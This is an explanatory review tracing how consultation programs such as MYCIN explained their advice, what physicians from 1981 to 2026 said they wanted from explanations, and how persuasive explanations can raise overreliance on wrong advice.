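# Explanations, trust and overreliance: from physician surveys of the 1980s to experiments with explainable AI

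## Consultation programs, explanations, trust and reliance

A consultation program is a computer program that takes facts about a case and gives advice, such as a diagnosis or a treatment, to a professional, who then decides. Researchers were building such programs for medicine in the early 1970s from rules that specialists dictated. Most such programs today learn from data instead. Here, an explanation is anything the program displays to account for its advice, such as the rules it applied, the part of an X-ray that counted most, or a paragraph of reasons.

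Designers hoped that showing a program's reasons would make professionals more willing to accept it and help them notice when its advice was wrong. Physicians in a 1981 survey rated the ability to explain advice as the most important feature of a consultation program. The two goals can conflict, because an explanation that makes all advice more convincing, right or wrong, increases acceptance without helping users detect errors. Many later experiments have found this effect.

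### How MYCIN explained itself

The best-documented early example is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on which organism was likely causing a bacterial infection and which antibiotic to give. In its grant application of October 1973, reproduced in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the group already promised an explanation facility, the part of the program that shows the user which rules or reasons led to its question or advice.

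MYCIN was an expert system, a program that stores specialists' knowledge as explicit statements, apart from the general procedure that draws conclusions from them. Its statements were if-then rules, and the collection grew to about 500, according to van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. One of them, RULE037, amounted to this:

> If the organism is gram-negative (as shown by a standard staining test), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

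The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Physicians who were unsure of a fact could grade their answers in a similar way. When a rule had several conditions, MYCIN reduced the certainty of the conclusion according to the least certain condition.

The program worked backwards from what it had to establish. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules whose conclusions concerned identity. One of them, RULE003, depended on the organism's category, so MYCIN made the category a separate goal and looked up the rules that bore on it. One of those, RULE037, depended on whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule could supply that fact, so the program prompted the physician for it.

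*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a session that had reached this point at question 15. Instead of answering, the physician typed WHY. MYCIN restated the query in full to show how it had interpreted the word, then displayed RULE037 in two parts: the conditions it had already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, facultative), and the condition still open, with the conclusion that would follow. A second WHY moved one step up the chain. MYCIN now showed that the category would help to identify the organism, and displayed RULE003, which compares the organism with the members of its category and treats a match as strong evidence (0.9).

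The lines of these answers were numbered, so the physician could also go down the chain by typing HOW and a line number. When the physician typed HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN had established that the organism was facultative, the program cited RULE027, which had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the physician typed HOW 1.1 to ask the same about the gram stain, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the physician had answered earlier. After the session, a physician could type questions in simple English, including why the program had ruled something out. It had ruled out streptococcus, for example, because the relevant rule required a spherical organism and this one was a rod.

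A physician could use these displays to locate an error, such as a mistyped laboratory result or a rule that did not suit the patient. The displays came from the same rules and session record as the advice.

William Clancey found a limit to MYCIN's explanations when he tried to teach medical students with its rules. His paper *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN could show that it had applied the rule but stored no justification for it. It also could not explain why it pursued one hypothesis before another, since it tried rules in the order in which the developers had entered them. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, by Wallis and Shortliffe, similarly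 concludes that MYCIN's answers accurately described part of its reasoning but often left out causes that an expert knows and a novice needs. A specialist who read the tetracycline rule could supply the missing reason and judge whether the rule applied, whereas a student could only follow it.

The WHY command grew out of a debugging tool. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's developers recall a command named RULE that showed programmers the current rule in program code. They realised that an English translation would partly justify the program's questions to a physician, and a colleague later extended the command into WHY and HOW. Looking back, they listed five reasons for wanting an expert system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They tied the last two to the physician's moral and legal responsibility, arguing that someone who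 answers for a decision must understand the advice and sometimes needs persuading that it is sound. But persuasion can harm the patient when the advice is wrong. MYCIN never entered routine patient care, according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, so it provided no test of these effects in hospitals.

### Kinds of explanation in use today

A neural network trained on a million images contains no rule that a program could print. Developers therefore usually add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterward. Four kinds of explanation recur in the experiments.

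Feature weights are numbers that show how far each input pushed a program's output up or down. A program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 70% might list a high lactate level as adding 20 points and a normal blood pressure as subtracting 5. Two common methods for calculating them are LIME, which varies the input slightly and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in output, and SHAP, which divides the output among the features using a game theory formula for sharing joint winnings.

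A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affected a model's output. On a chest X-ray that a model has labelled as pneumonia, the map might colour a patch of the lower left lung. The radiologist can see where to look but has to work out what the model picked up there.

Some programs display similar past cases. A program that judges a mole to be probably malignant might also show the five most similar photographs in an archive, each with the diagnosis from a later biopsy. The user can then judge whether they really resemble the mole.

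Written rationales give reasons in ordinary language and today usually come from a language model. Alongside a suggested diagnosis of a blood clot in the lung, the model might generate a paragraph citing the patient's sudden breathlessness, fast pulse and recent surgery. The paragraph reads like a colleague's reasoning, but it may not describe the computation that produced the diagnosis.

Explanations of all four kinds can be wrong while the advice is right, or plausible while the advice is wrong. They can also contradict each other. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that post-hoc methods often give conflicting signals about the same model and the same case. To help catch errors, an explanation must be checkable, meaning that a particular user, with their knowledge and time, can use it to find out that the advice is wrong. A radiologist may be able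 to check a saliency map that is useless to a general practitioner.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice when making a decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability and reliance as acting on the advice.

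People's trust in a system does not always match their reliance on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may have to rely on a system they trust little, or may trust a system highly because it happens to agree with them. They reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately. If a physician says that explanations would increase her trust, we therefore still don't know how she would respond to a wrong diagnosis from the system.

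To judge reliance one has to know whether the advice was right. That gives four outcomes:

| | User follows the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance and underreliance can occur in the same group of people. In the question-answering teams of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), wrong advice misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct, and people failed to benefit from right advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them. Counting only overreliance would have left out the more frequent error.

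"Follows" in the table means only that the final decision matches the advice, so the left-hand column also includes users who would have reached the same decision alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that one cannot infer reliance when the user and the system agreed from the start. Finer measures avoid this problem, but they need a record of the user's first decision.

### More following and better judgement

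When each case has only two possible answers, a user who rejects wrong advice automatically picks the right one. Appropriate reliance is then the same as accuracy, and *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) treats it that way. For example, if the advice is right in 80 of 100 cases, and users follow 70% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice, they make 56 right decisions by following right advice and 12 by rejecting wrong advice, for a total of 68.

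If an explanation raises both rates by 10 points, users follow 80% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong, and the score rises to 74. The gap between the two rates is still 30 points, so by that measure users are no better at telling good advice from bad. If the advice is right in only 40 of 100 cases, the same change in behaviour lowers the score.

| Advice right in | Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions |
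|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 cases | No | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| 80 of 100 cases | Yes | 64 | 10 | 74 |
| 40 of 100 cases | No | 28 | 36 | 64 |
| 40 of 100 cases | Yes | 32 | 30 | 62 |

In general, write *p* for the share of right advice, *r* for the rate at which users follow right advice and *w* for the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Accuracy is *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*). If both rates rise by *d*, the first term grows by *pd* and the second shrinks by (1 − *p*)*d*, so

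change in accuracy = *d*(2*p* − 1).

With *d* = 0.1 this gives +0.06 at *p* = 0.8 and −0.02 at *p* = 0.4. The sign depends only on whether the advice is right more than half the time. An experimenter testing the same persuasive explanation on the same people will therefore tend to find that it improves decisions if the program is accurate and worsens them if the program is poor.

Accuracy can rise even when users get worse at telling right advice from wrong. In the example of a program that is right in 80 of 100 cases, an explanation might lead users to follow right advice 5 points more often and wrong advice 15 points more often. The gap between the two rates would shrink from 30 points to 20, but the number of correct decisions would still rise from 68 to 69 in 100.

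The threshold of one half comes from the assumption that both rates rise equally. An explanation might instead make users abandon their first answer in some extra share *s* of the cases where they and the program disagree. The change in accuracy is then *s*(*p* − *h*), where *h* is the share of cases users get right alone, so the explanation harms users who are right 70% of the time if the program is right 60% of the time. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong from the general readiness to take advice, reports the same pattern, with more advice-taking helping when the system is much better than the person and hurting when it is worse.

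Mishra and colleagues observed something close to the worked example. Their 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations in ordinary language made decisions more accurate, but because people followed the advice more, whether or not it was correct.

How often people follow advice overall does not show whether they rely on it appropriately either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates that if advice is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice they follow. One test listed in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) counts reliance as excessive when people accept advice more often than the system is right. Before the explanation, the users in the example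 above follow 64 of 100 recommendations from a program that is right 80 times, so by this test they do not rely on it too much. They still accept 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations, and 10 after the explanation.

Both scores, 68 and 74, are also below the 80 that the program would get alone. Users who follow all of its advice will only match it. Complementary performance, in which a person and a system together decide better than either does alone, requires users to get better at picking out the program's errors.

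A count of right decisions also gives every error the same weight. The explanation in the example leads users to accept eight more pieces of right advice and two more pieces of wrong advice. If accepting a wrong recommendation does more than four times the harm of rejecting a right one, as it might with a dangerous drug, the explanation does net harm even though the number of right decisions rises by six. Because *p* is an average, a program that is right in 80% of all cases may be right in only 40% of cases of some rare kind. For those patients, the same explanation would lower the accuracy of users' decisions.

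## What physicians said they wanted, from 1972 to 2026

Researchers had been asking physicians about computers for more than a decade before anyone asked them what a consultation program should be able to do. Teach and Shortliffe recount in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (1981) that a 1968 survey found little interest or faith in computers among physicians. Startsman and Robinson reported more favourable attitudes in 1972. Melhorn and coworkers followed up that study in 1979 and got almost identical results, but noted that physicians might be reluctant to accept computers in clinical work. These questionnaires covered medical computing in general. Teach and Shortliffe borrowed the format of the 1972 questionnaire and wrote new questions about what a program would have to do before physicians would accept it.

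### The Stanford survey

Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, ran the survey in connection with a tutorial on medical computing that Stanford held in August 1980. About a month before the course, they mailed the questionnaire to everyone who had registered, and 85 physicians (90% of those registered) returned it. For comparison, they drew a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated physicians from the surrounding community who had been invited to the tutorial but had not signed up. Sixty-one of them (41%) returned the questionnaire, for a total of 146 responses.

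The two groups were similar in specialty, years since graduation and experience with computers. Of the whole sample, 46% reported no computing experience and 22% reported extensive experience, which included designing computing systems. Twenty-nine non-physicians, mostly researchers attending the tutorial, also filled in the form.

On the first of the questionnaire's three scales, Acceptance, physicians marked which of eight applications they would accept, from computerised medical records to computers that would take the place of physicians in underserved areas. On average they accepted 5.5 of the eight. Surgeons accepted fewer (4.35) than physicians in fields such as internal medicine and paediatrics (6.03). Physicians were more likely to accept applications that helped with clinical work than those that took over a task they traditionally did themselves.

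The Expectations scale listed 17 possible effects of consultation programs, nearly all of them unwelcome, and a positive score meant physicians thought the effect unlikely. The average score was mildly optimistic (0.42). Physicians did expect the programs to increase government control of their practice (−0.26), lead patients to blame them for errors (−0.23) and raise costs (−0.14). Academics were more optimistic (0.55) than private practitioners (0.22), and physicians with a great deal of computing experience were more optimistic (0.63) than those with little or none (0.24).

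The Demands scale consisted of 15 statements about what consultation programs should do or be. Physicians rated each on a five-point scale from strong disagreement (−2) to strong agreement (+2).

| Consultation programs should... | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| explain their diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 | 0.81 |
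| display an understanding of their own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| display common sense | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 | 1.20 |
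| respond to voice command without typing | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| greatly reduce what physicians must learn and remember | −0.08 | 1.34 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 1.31 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 | 1.13 |

Explanation had the highest mean and the smallest spread, so physicians agreed about it more than about anything else on the list. The non-physicians also ranked it first, with a mean of 1.78 out of 2. Subgroups with different Expectations about what programs would do to medicine, such as academics and sceptical private practitioners, gave much the same Demand ratings for what they wanted from a program.

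Half of the tutorial participants filled in the questionnaire again at the end of the course. Their mean Demand rating had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, although the statements ranked in the same order. Their Acceptance was already high and hardly moved (5.8 applications before, 6.0 after). Teach and Shortliffe thought the physicians had raised their demands because they had learned more about what such programs could do. They also concluded that physicians were serious about these demands, because they were uniform across subgroups both before and after the course. But only the tutorial group answered twice, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise came from answering the same questions a second time. Those who stayed to fill in the form may also have been more engaged than the rest, although they matched the full group on specialty, experience and the other background questions. The course's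 15 teachers were also all active researchers in consultation programs, and had used the tutorial to present their work and goals.

### What the Demand ratings can show

Explanation is at the top of the table and the two statements about errors are near the bottom. This ranking might seem to show that physicians cared more about explanation than about accuracy, and Teach and Shortliffe came close to reading it that way. They ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike, and the two statements about errors formed their own group. They labelled it as demands about system accuracy and reported that physicians rated it relatively unimportant.

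Both statements are about perfection, however. A physician who disagrees that a program should never make a wrong diagnosis may think the standard impossible, since no colleague meets it either, but might still insist that the program be right as often as a good specialist. The scale had no statement about ordinary accuracy, such as "should be right as often as an expert", so we can't tell where physicians would have ranked it. Physicians were also divided on perfection (the standard deviations were about 1.3), and a fair number favoured it.

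The format also lets a physician rate every statement highly, and so demand explanation, portability and common sense all at once. The tutorial group did something like this when it raised all its demands. To find out whether physicians would give up some accuracy for an explanation, a researcher has to offer them a choice between, say, a program that is right 95% of the time and gives no reasons and one that is right 85% of the time and does. Teach and Shortliffe offered no such choice. They still wrote that physicians would clearly reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, even one with impressive diagnostic accuracy, which may be true but does not follow from the ratings.

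The respondents were also judging programs that hardly any of them could have used. Shortliffe and Clancey, in *Anticipating the Second Decade* (1984), conceded that after more than ten years of hearing about the promise of clinical computing, the profession had yet to see a widely accepted decision support system. A physician who agreed in 1980 that a program should explain its advice was picturing a conversation with a knowledgeable consultant. Nobody had tested whether she would notice a wrong recommendation that came with a plausible reason.

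Teach and Shortliffe thought their questionnaire had probably influenced the answers to its last question, where 75% of physicians agreed that medical computing should count as basic medical research. They were inconsistent about whether their sample represented physicians elsewhere. In a footnote, they warned that the results could not be generalised with certainty to the whole country because nearly all the tutorial participants were academics or had academic ties. But in their recommendations, they wrote that there was no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey.

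The researchers recommended that a program justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". These aims conflict when the advice is wrong, because a persuasive justification makes a physician more likely to accept an error that an understandable one might have exposed. The physicians had endorsed only the statement that programs should be able to explain their decisions. The researchers added persuasiveness, which fits the reasons that MYCIN's developers gave for explanation, including acceptance and persuasion.

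The survey quickly became a research agenda. Shortliffe and Clancey used its six top-rated demands as criteria for judging new programs, and pointed out that no existing program met all of them. They noted that four of the six, including explanation, were central problems in artificial intelligence. They also described the purpose of explanation more carefully than the 1981 recommendation had. A program that reasons with explicit rules, they wrote, can show physicians how it reached its advice, "thereby allowing the user to decide whether to follow the system's recommendations".

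### Surveys of physicians in the 1980s and 1990s

Most later surveys again covered computers in general. *Why doctors don't use computers*, from the mid-1980s, compared the attitudes of 644 practising physicians, 141 residents (physicians in specialist training) and 148 medical students. All three groups saw that computers could improve patient care. They worried about government and hospital control, privacy, and legal and ethical problems, and the practising physicians worried most about what computers would do to their professional role and the organisation of their practice. Government control had also been the most common worry in the Stanford survey. In the mid-1980s survey, attitudes depended little on experience with computers, whereas the experienced physicians in the Stanford survey had been more optimistic.

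The closest successor to the Stanford survey came from Britain. For *Consultant Attitudes on the Impact of Computers*, Munday and Young (1993) mailed a questionnaire to 846 consultants (senior hospital specialists) and received 471 replies (56%). Like Teach and Shortliffe, they asked separately about demands and expectations, but their questions concerned information systems for tasks such as medical audit. Consultants who did not use computers had more negative expectations than those who did, but the two groups made very similar demands.

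In two countries, more than a decade apart, physicians with and without computer experience had different expectations but made nearly identical demands. Munday and Young concluded that designers should supply the features physicians demanded and try to reduce non-users' concerns, much as Teach and Shortliffe had. The uniform demands may also reflect how hard it is to disagree that a program should be able to explain itself or be easy to reach. A statement that almost everyone endorses cannot distinguish people who would use a feature from those who merely approve of it.

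### Clinicians' answers since 2020

Clinicians still say they want explanations when asked directly. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) discusses a survey that Diprose and colleagues published in 2020, in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred AI that could explain itself. As in the Stanford survey, nobody asked these physicians how much accuracy they would give up for explanations.

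*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (2024) reports a similar answer from German anaesthesiologists and internists about a proposed program that would predict the wishes of patients who are unconscious or otherwise unable to decide. The physicians did not reject the idea but considered explanations a necessary safeguard. Those who put a higher priority on explanations were slightly less willing to accept the program (a correlation of −0.14). The relationship is weak, but it runs against the hope that explanation leads to acceptance. Some physicians may be expressing doubt about the whole idea when they insist on an explanation, and adding an explanation facility would not remove that doubt.

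Interviews give a more qualified picture. *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025) reports interviews with clinicians about programs that interpret electrocardiograms, the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Most did not particularly want to understand how a program reached its decision, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. Some pointed out that the programs already on their wards give no reasons. Others compared the programs with their own reading of a tracing, which is partly instinct after years of practice. In an emergency, they said, nobody has time to reason about a computer's output. One participant said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less". A few did want explanations, partly to learn where a program was weak.

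The condition that accuracy be guaranteed matters a great deal, because a program with high average accuracy in test cases can still misread the tracing in front of the physician, for example if the patient is of a rare kind. The few physicians who wanted to know a program's weaknesses were asking for help with this problem, which the others had assumed did not exist.

Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 clinical experts in Australian critical care about programs that warn when a patient is deteriorating. The experts valued explanations mainly in complex or unfamiliar situations, and only if the explanations were clear, plausible and something they could act on. Rahman and colleagues concluded that explanations are critical for establishing trust at first but matter less as clinicians gain expertise and become familiar with the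 program. This makes sense, since someone who has seen a program's warnings come true for a year has better evidence than an explanation can give. But these clinicians most wanted explanations in the situations they know least about, where they are also least able to tell a sound explanation from one that only sounds plausible.

Perfusionists run the heart-lung machine during open-heart surgery and have to act within seconds. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (2026) found that they too wanted to stay in control, with advice that was optional and did not intrude on their work. Of three explanation formats, they preferred a decision tree, a diagram of branching conditions that leads to the recommendation, over a chart of probabilities and an example of what would have changed the advice. One of them liked that the tree also let them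 construct their own decision. They also wanted to look at explanations after the operation to review it. The decision tree is the most similar of the three formats to the rules that MYCIN displayed, since a user can follow it condition by condition.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviewed 51 studies. In 20 of the 22 explicit assessments of usefulness, clinicians found the explanations useful and thought they could fit into their work. The review treats this as evidence that clinicians consistently value explanations when their views are measured properly. However, more than half of the studies never made such an assessment, and those that did may have had the most promising explanations. Preferences also varied. In the largest user study, clinicians much preferred counterfactual explanations, which show how the image or data would have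 to change for the output to change, to the feature weights that LIME produces. In another comparison, SHAP came first in 58% of cases. In a third study, radiologists reading prostate scans rated every method poorly.

These results broadly show that clinicians in the 2020s still favour explanations when asked about them in isolation, but many treat them as dispensable when accuracy, time or familiarity is also considered. We cannot tell whether the demand has grown or shrunk since 1981, because researchers have asked different people different questions about different programs. The samples also still tend to be biased towards universities, as Teach and Shortliffe's was. *Primary Care Provider Preferences Regarding Artificial Intelligence in Point-of-Care Cancer Screening* (2025) notes that most of its respondents worked in clinics affiliated with one academic medical center in the northeastern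 United States, and that such clinicians may have encountered more AI tools and may view them more favourably.

### Choosing between explanation and accuracy

Unlike the Demands scale, a discrete choice experiment asks people to give something up. The researcher invents several products that differ in a few properties, such as accuracy, price and whether they give explanations, and asks the participant to pick one. From a dozen or so choices by each of several hundred people, a statistical model can estimate how much each property adds to a product's appeal. The relative importance of a property is the difference in appeal between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of these differences over all properties.

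This measure depends heavily on the levels the researcher chose. Suppose that raising accuracy from 85% to 95% adds 1.0 to a product's appeal and that an explanation adds 0.5. The relative importance of accuracy is then 1.0/1.5, or 67%, and that of explanation is 33%. Suppose the researcher instead offers the same people products that are 90% or 92% accurate. If they value the explanation and each percentage point of accuracy as much as before, accuracy adds only 0.2, and the relative importance of explanation rises to 0.5/0.7, or 71%.

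*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), a Danish experiment with 1,027 members of the public, reports a relative importance of 46.8% for having a physician responsible for decisions, 27.3% for receiving an explanation and 6.6% for performance. But none of the systems on offer performed worse than physicians, and the researchers acknowledge that including a worse one would probably have raised the weight given to performance. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey in Singapore, adapted the Danish questionnaire.

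*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments from 27 studies with patients, clinicians or the public. Some experiments covered several uses of AI, and effectiveness, which usually meant accuracy, ranked first in 17 of 30 uses. By the review's tabulation, 11 of the 28 experiments included explanation as a property. Effectiveness ranked first in eight of these and responsibility in two, the Danish and Singaporean ones. Explanation ranked first in one, among 300 members of the public in South Africa, in an experiment that did not include effectiveness. In an experiment with 396 Chinese patients, explanation ranked last.

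Three of the 11 experiments had clinicians as participants, and effectiveness mattered most to them in each. In one, 91 American primary care providers chose among AI products for breast cancer screening. The products differed in six ways, including sensitivity (the share of cancers a test finds), specificity (the share of healthy women it correctly clears) and how understandable the AI's decisions were. In another, 66 American radiologists chose among tools for breast imaging. In the third, 82 professionals in Australian radiation oncology would have given up 111 minutes of time savings to keep accuracy from falling below its current level, and 32 minutes for a program that assisted them instead of acting by itself.

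These results are the most direct evidence that clinicians value accuracy above explanation when they have to choose, but they rest on 239 people in two countries. Effectiveness did not come first in every experiment with clinicians. In Ghana, 362 clinicians ranked interaction with the program first and effectiveness last. Dutch trauma surgeons cared most about how the program presented its results. In *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, von Wedel and Hagist (2022) offered German radiologists tools that differed in provider, application, effect on quality, time savings and price, and time savings mattered most. None of these three experiments included explanations among the features, so they cannot show how much clinicians would have wanted them.

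Members of the public have faced a harder choice, between accuracy and explanation. In February 2019, van der Veer and colleagues studied two citizens' juries, in which ordinary people hear evidence from experts and deliberate before they vote. The juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each had 18 members and met for five days to compare three systems. An expert system gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, was as accurate as a human expert and gave a partial explanation. A deep learning system was more accurate than any human expert but gave no explanation.

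| Scenario | Expert system, full explanation | Random forest, partial explanation | Deep learning, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two medical scenarios, 86% and 92% of the 36 jurors voted for the most accurate system, but in the other two scenarios most of them did not. One juror reasoned that an explanation is secondary because there is no basis for treatment without an accurate diagnosis. Jurors who wanted explanations argued that people could learn from them and could use them to find and correct bias. Finding and correcting bias sounds closer to what a physician would want an explanation for. However, the jurors were mostly considering the person affected by the decision, such as a stroke patient, who cannot do much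 with the reasons, whereas a physician has to sign off the diagnosis.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) contrasts the juries with a survey of dermatology patients, who gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (a relative importance of 26.6% against 20.6%). Patients with previous experience of AI leaned further towards explanation (29.5% against 16.0%), and 41.6% of patients said they would not rely on a system if neither they nor their clinician could trace how it decided. The paper attributes the difference between patients and juries to context and calls for more research. The format probably also explains part of it, because the juries were given three fixed options in which more explanation always came with less accuracy, whereas a survey of this kind varies the properties separately.

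Both the juries and the choice experiments have a more basic limitation, because the researchers tell participants how accurate each system is. The jurors knew that the deep learning system outperformed experts because the organisers had said so. The organisers had picked the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, without claiming that real systems perform that way. Once accuracy is settled, an explanation can be valued only for its own sake, for example as a courtesy to the patient. In a clinic, the physician does not know whether the program is right about this patient, and she may want an explanation to find out. Participants can therefore prefer accuracy to explanation without contradicting a physician who demands explanations because she cares about accuracy.

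### Stated wishes and actual use

All the choice experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed used hypothetical products, and none compared people's choices with what they did afterwards. There is some evidence that attitudes affect behaviour. In the mid-1980s study of physicians, residents and students, attitudes towards computers significantly affected how much physicians used a hospital information system. But these were attitudes towards computers in general, so the study does not show whether physicians who ask for explanations will read them.

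In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten real COVID-19 cases with a model's prediction of whether the patient needed to be admitted. They rated three kinds of explanation on how understandable and actionable they were, and preferred SHAP because it was simple. They also followed the model's predictions 86% of the time on average, which the researchers considered a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. Ratings of clarity and usefulness cannot show whether an explanation reduces or increases that risk.

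Shortliffe and Clancey had already separated these questions in 1984. They proposed seven steps for evaluating a consultation program, starting with evidence that physicians need help and that the program performs as well as an expert. The later steps test whether physicians come back to the program when its use is optional, whether they follow its advice, whether their patients do better and whether the program is worth its cost. Most programs of the time had reached only the second step. Surveys of what physicians want can help a designer prepare for these steps, but they do not test any of them.

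## What happened when programs were put to use

By 1979, MYCIN had reached the second of those seven steps, expert-level performance. It could also explain its advice, as physicians said they wanted, yet it never entered routine care. Its developers later built ONCOCIN, a program for cancer clinics that physicians did use, and a group in Pittsburgh rebuilt its own diagnostic program after finding that the original took too long. These projects are the earliest evidence on whether explanations lead people to use a program, though none was designed to test this.

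### MYCIN's blinded evaluation

An earlier evaluation of MYCIN had been hard to interpret because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) therefore hid the source of every prescription from the judges.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten past patients with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, from a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. All ten were hard to diagnose. They included at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and at most three viral cases. The task was to choose drugs before the laboratory had identified the organism.

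MYCIN and eight people prescribed treatment from the same written case summaries. The people were five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student. They could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. The treatment each patient had actually received served as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged whether each prescription was equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The judges did not know that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

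| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or equivalent (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
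| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, but the best of them was only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. Yu and colleagues report a significant difference among the ten prescribers (p < 0.01). This is partly due to the low scores of the student and the resident. With only ten cases, it is safest to conclude that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists.

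The treatment actually given did as well as MYCIN on two of the three measures, but it often used more drugs than necessary. In eight of the ten cases, the hospital's physicians had prescribed two or three drugs, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN covered every treatable organism with fewer drugs. In three cases, however, it did not win the approval of most judges because it prescribed penicillin alone, and many of them wanted a broader combination until the laboratory result arrived. In one of these cases, four judges had chosen penicillin themselves, and the other four rated it unacceptable.

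The judges saw only the prescriptions, so the evaluation did not test MYCIN's explanations. Yu and colleagues listed the program's ability to justify its recommendations among the features that might help a physician. They left for later work the questions of whether physicians would accept the program and how it would affect patients.

The judges rejected 35% of MYCIN's prescriptions for these difficult cases. A physician using the program would not have known which ones, and so might have wanted an explanation. Yu and colleagues thought the program would be most valuable to physicians with little experience of a particular infection. Those physicians would also have had the most trouble deciding whether a rule about penicillin suited the patient.

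### Why MYCIN stayed in the laboratory

MYCIN worked and could have entered a clinical trial with little extra effort. In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, its developers explain that they did not run one because they expected physicians to reject the program for "mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance".

They doubted that physicians felt a need for it. Data on antibiotic use showed that prescribing could improve, but most physicians seemed satisfied with their own way of choosing antibiotics. Shortliffe and Clancey later made this felt need a general condition for choosing a medical problem to work on. They wrote that evidence that physicians as a group perform poorly will not necessarily convince an individual physician that he or she needs help.

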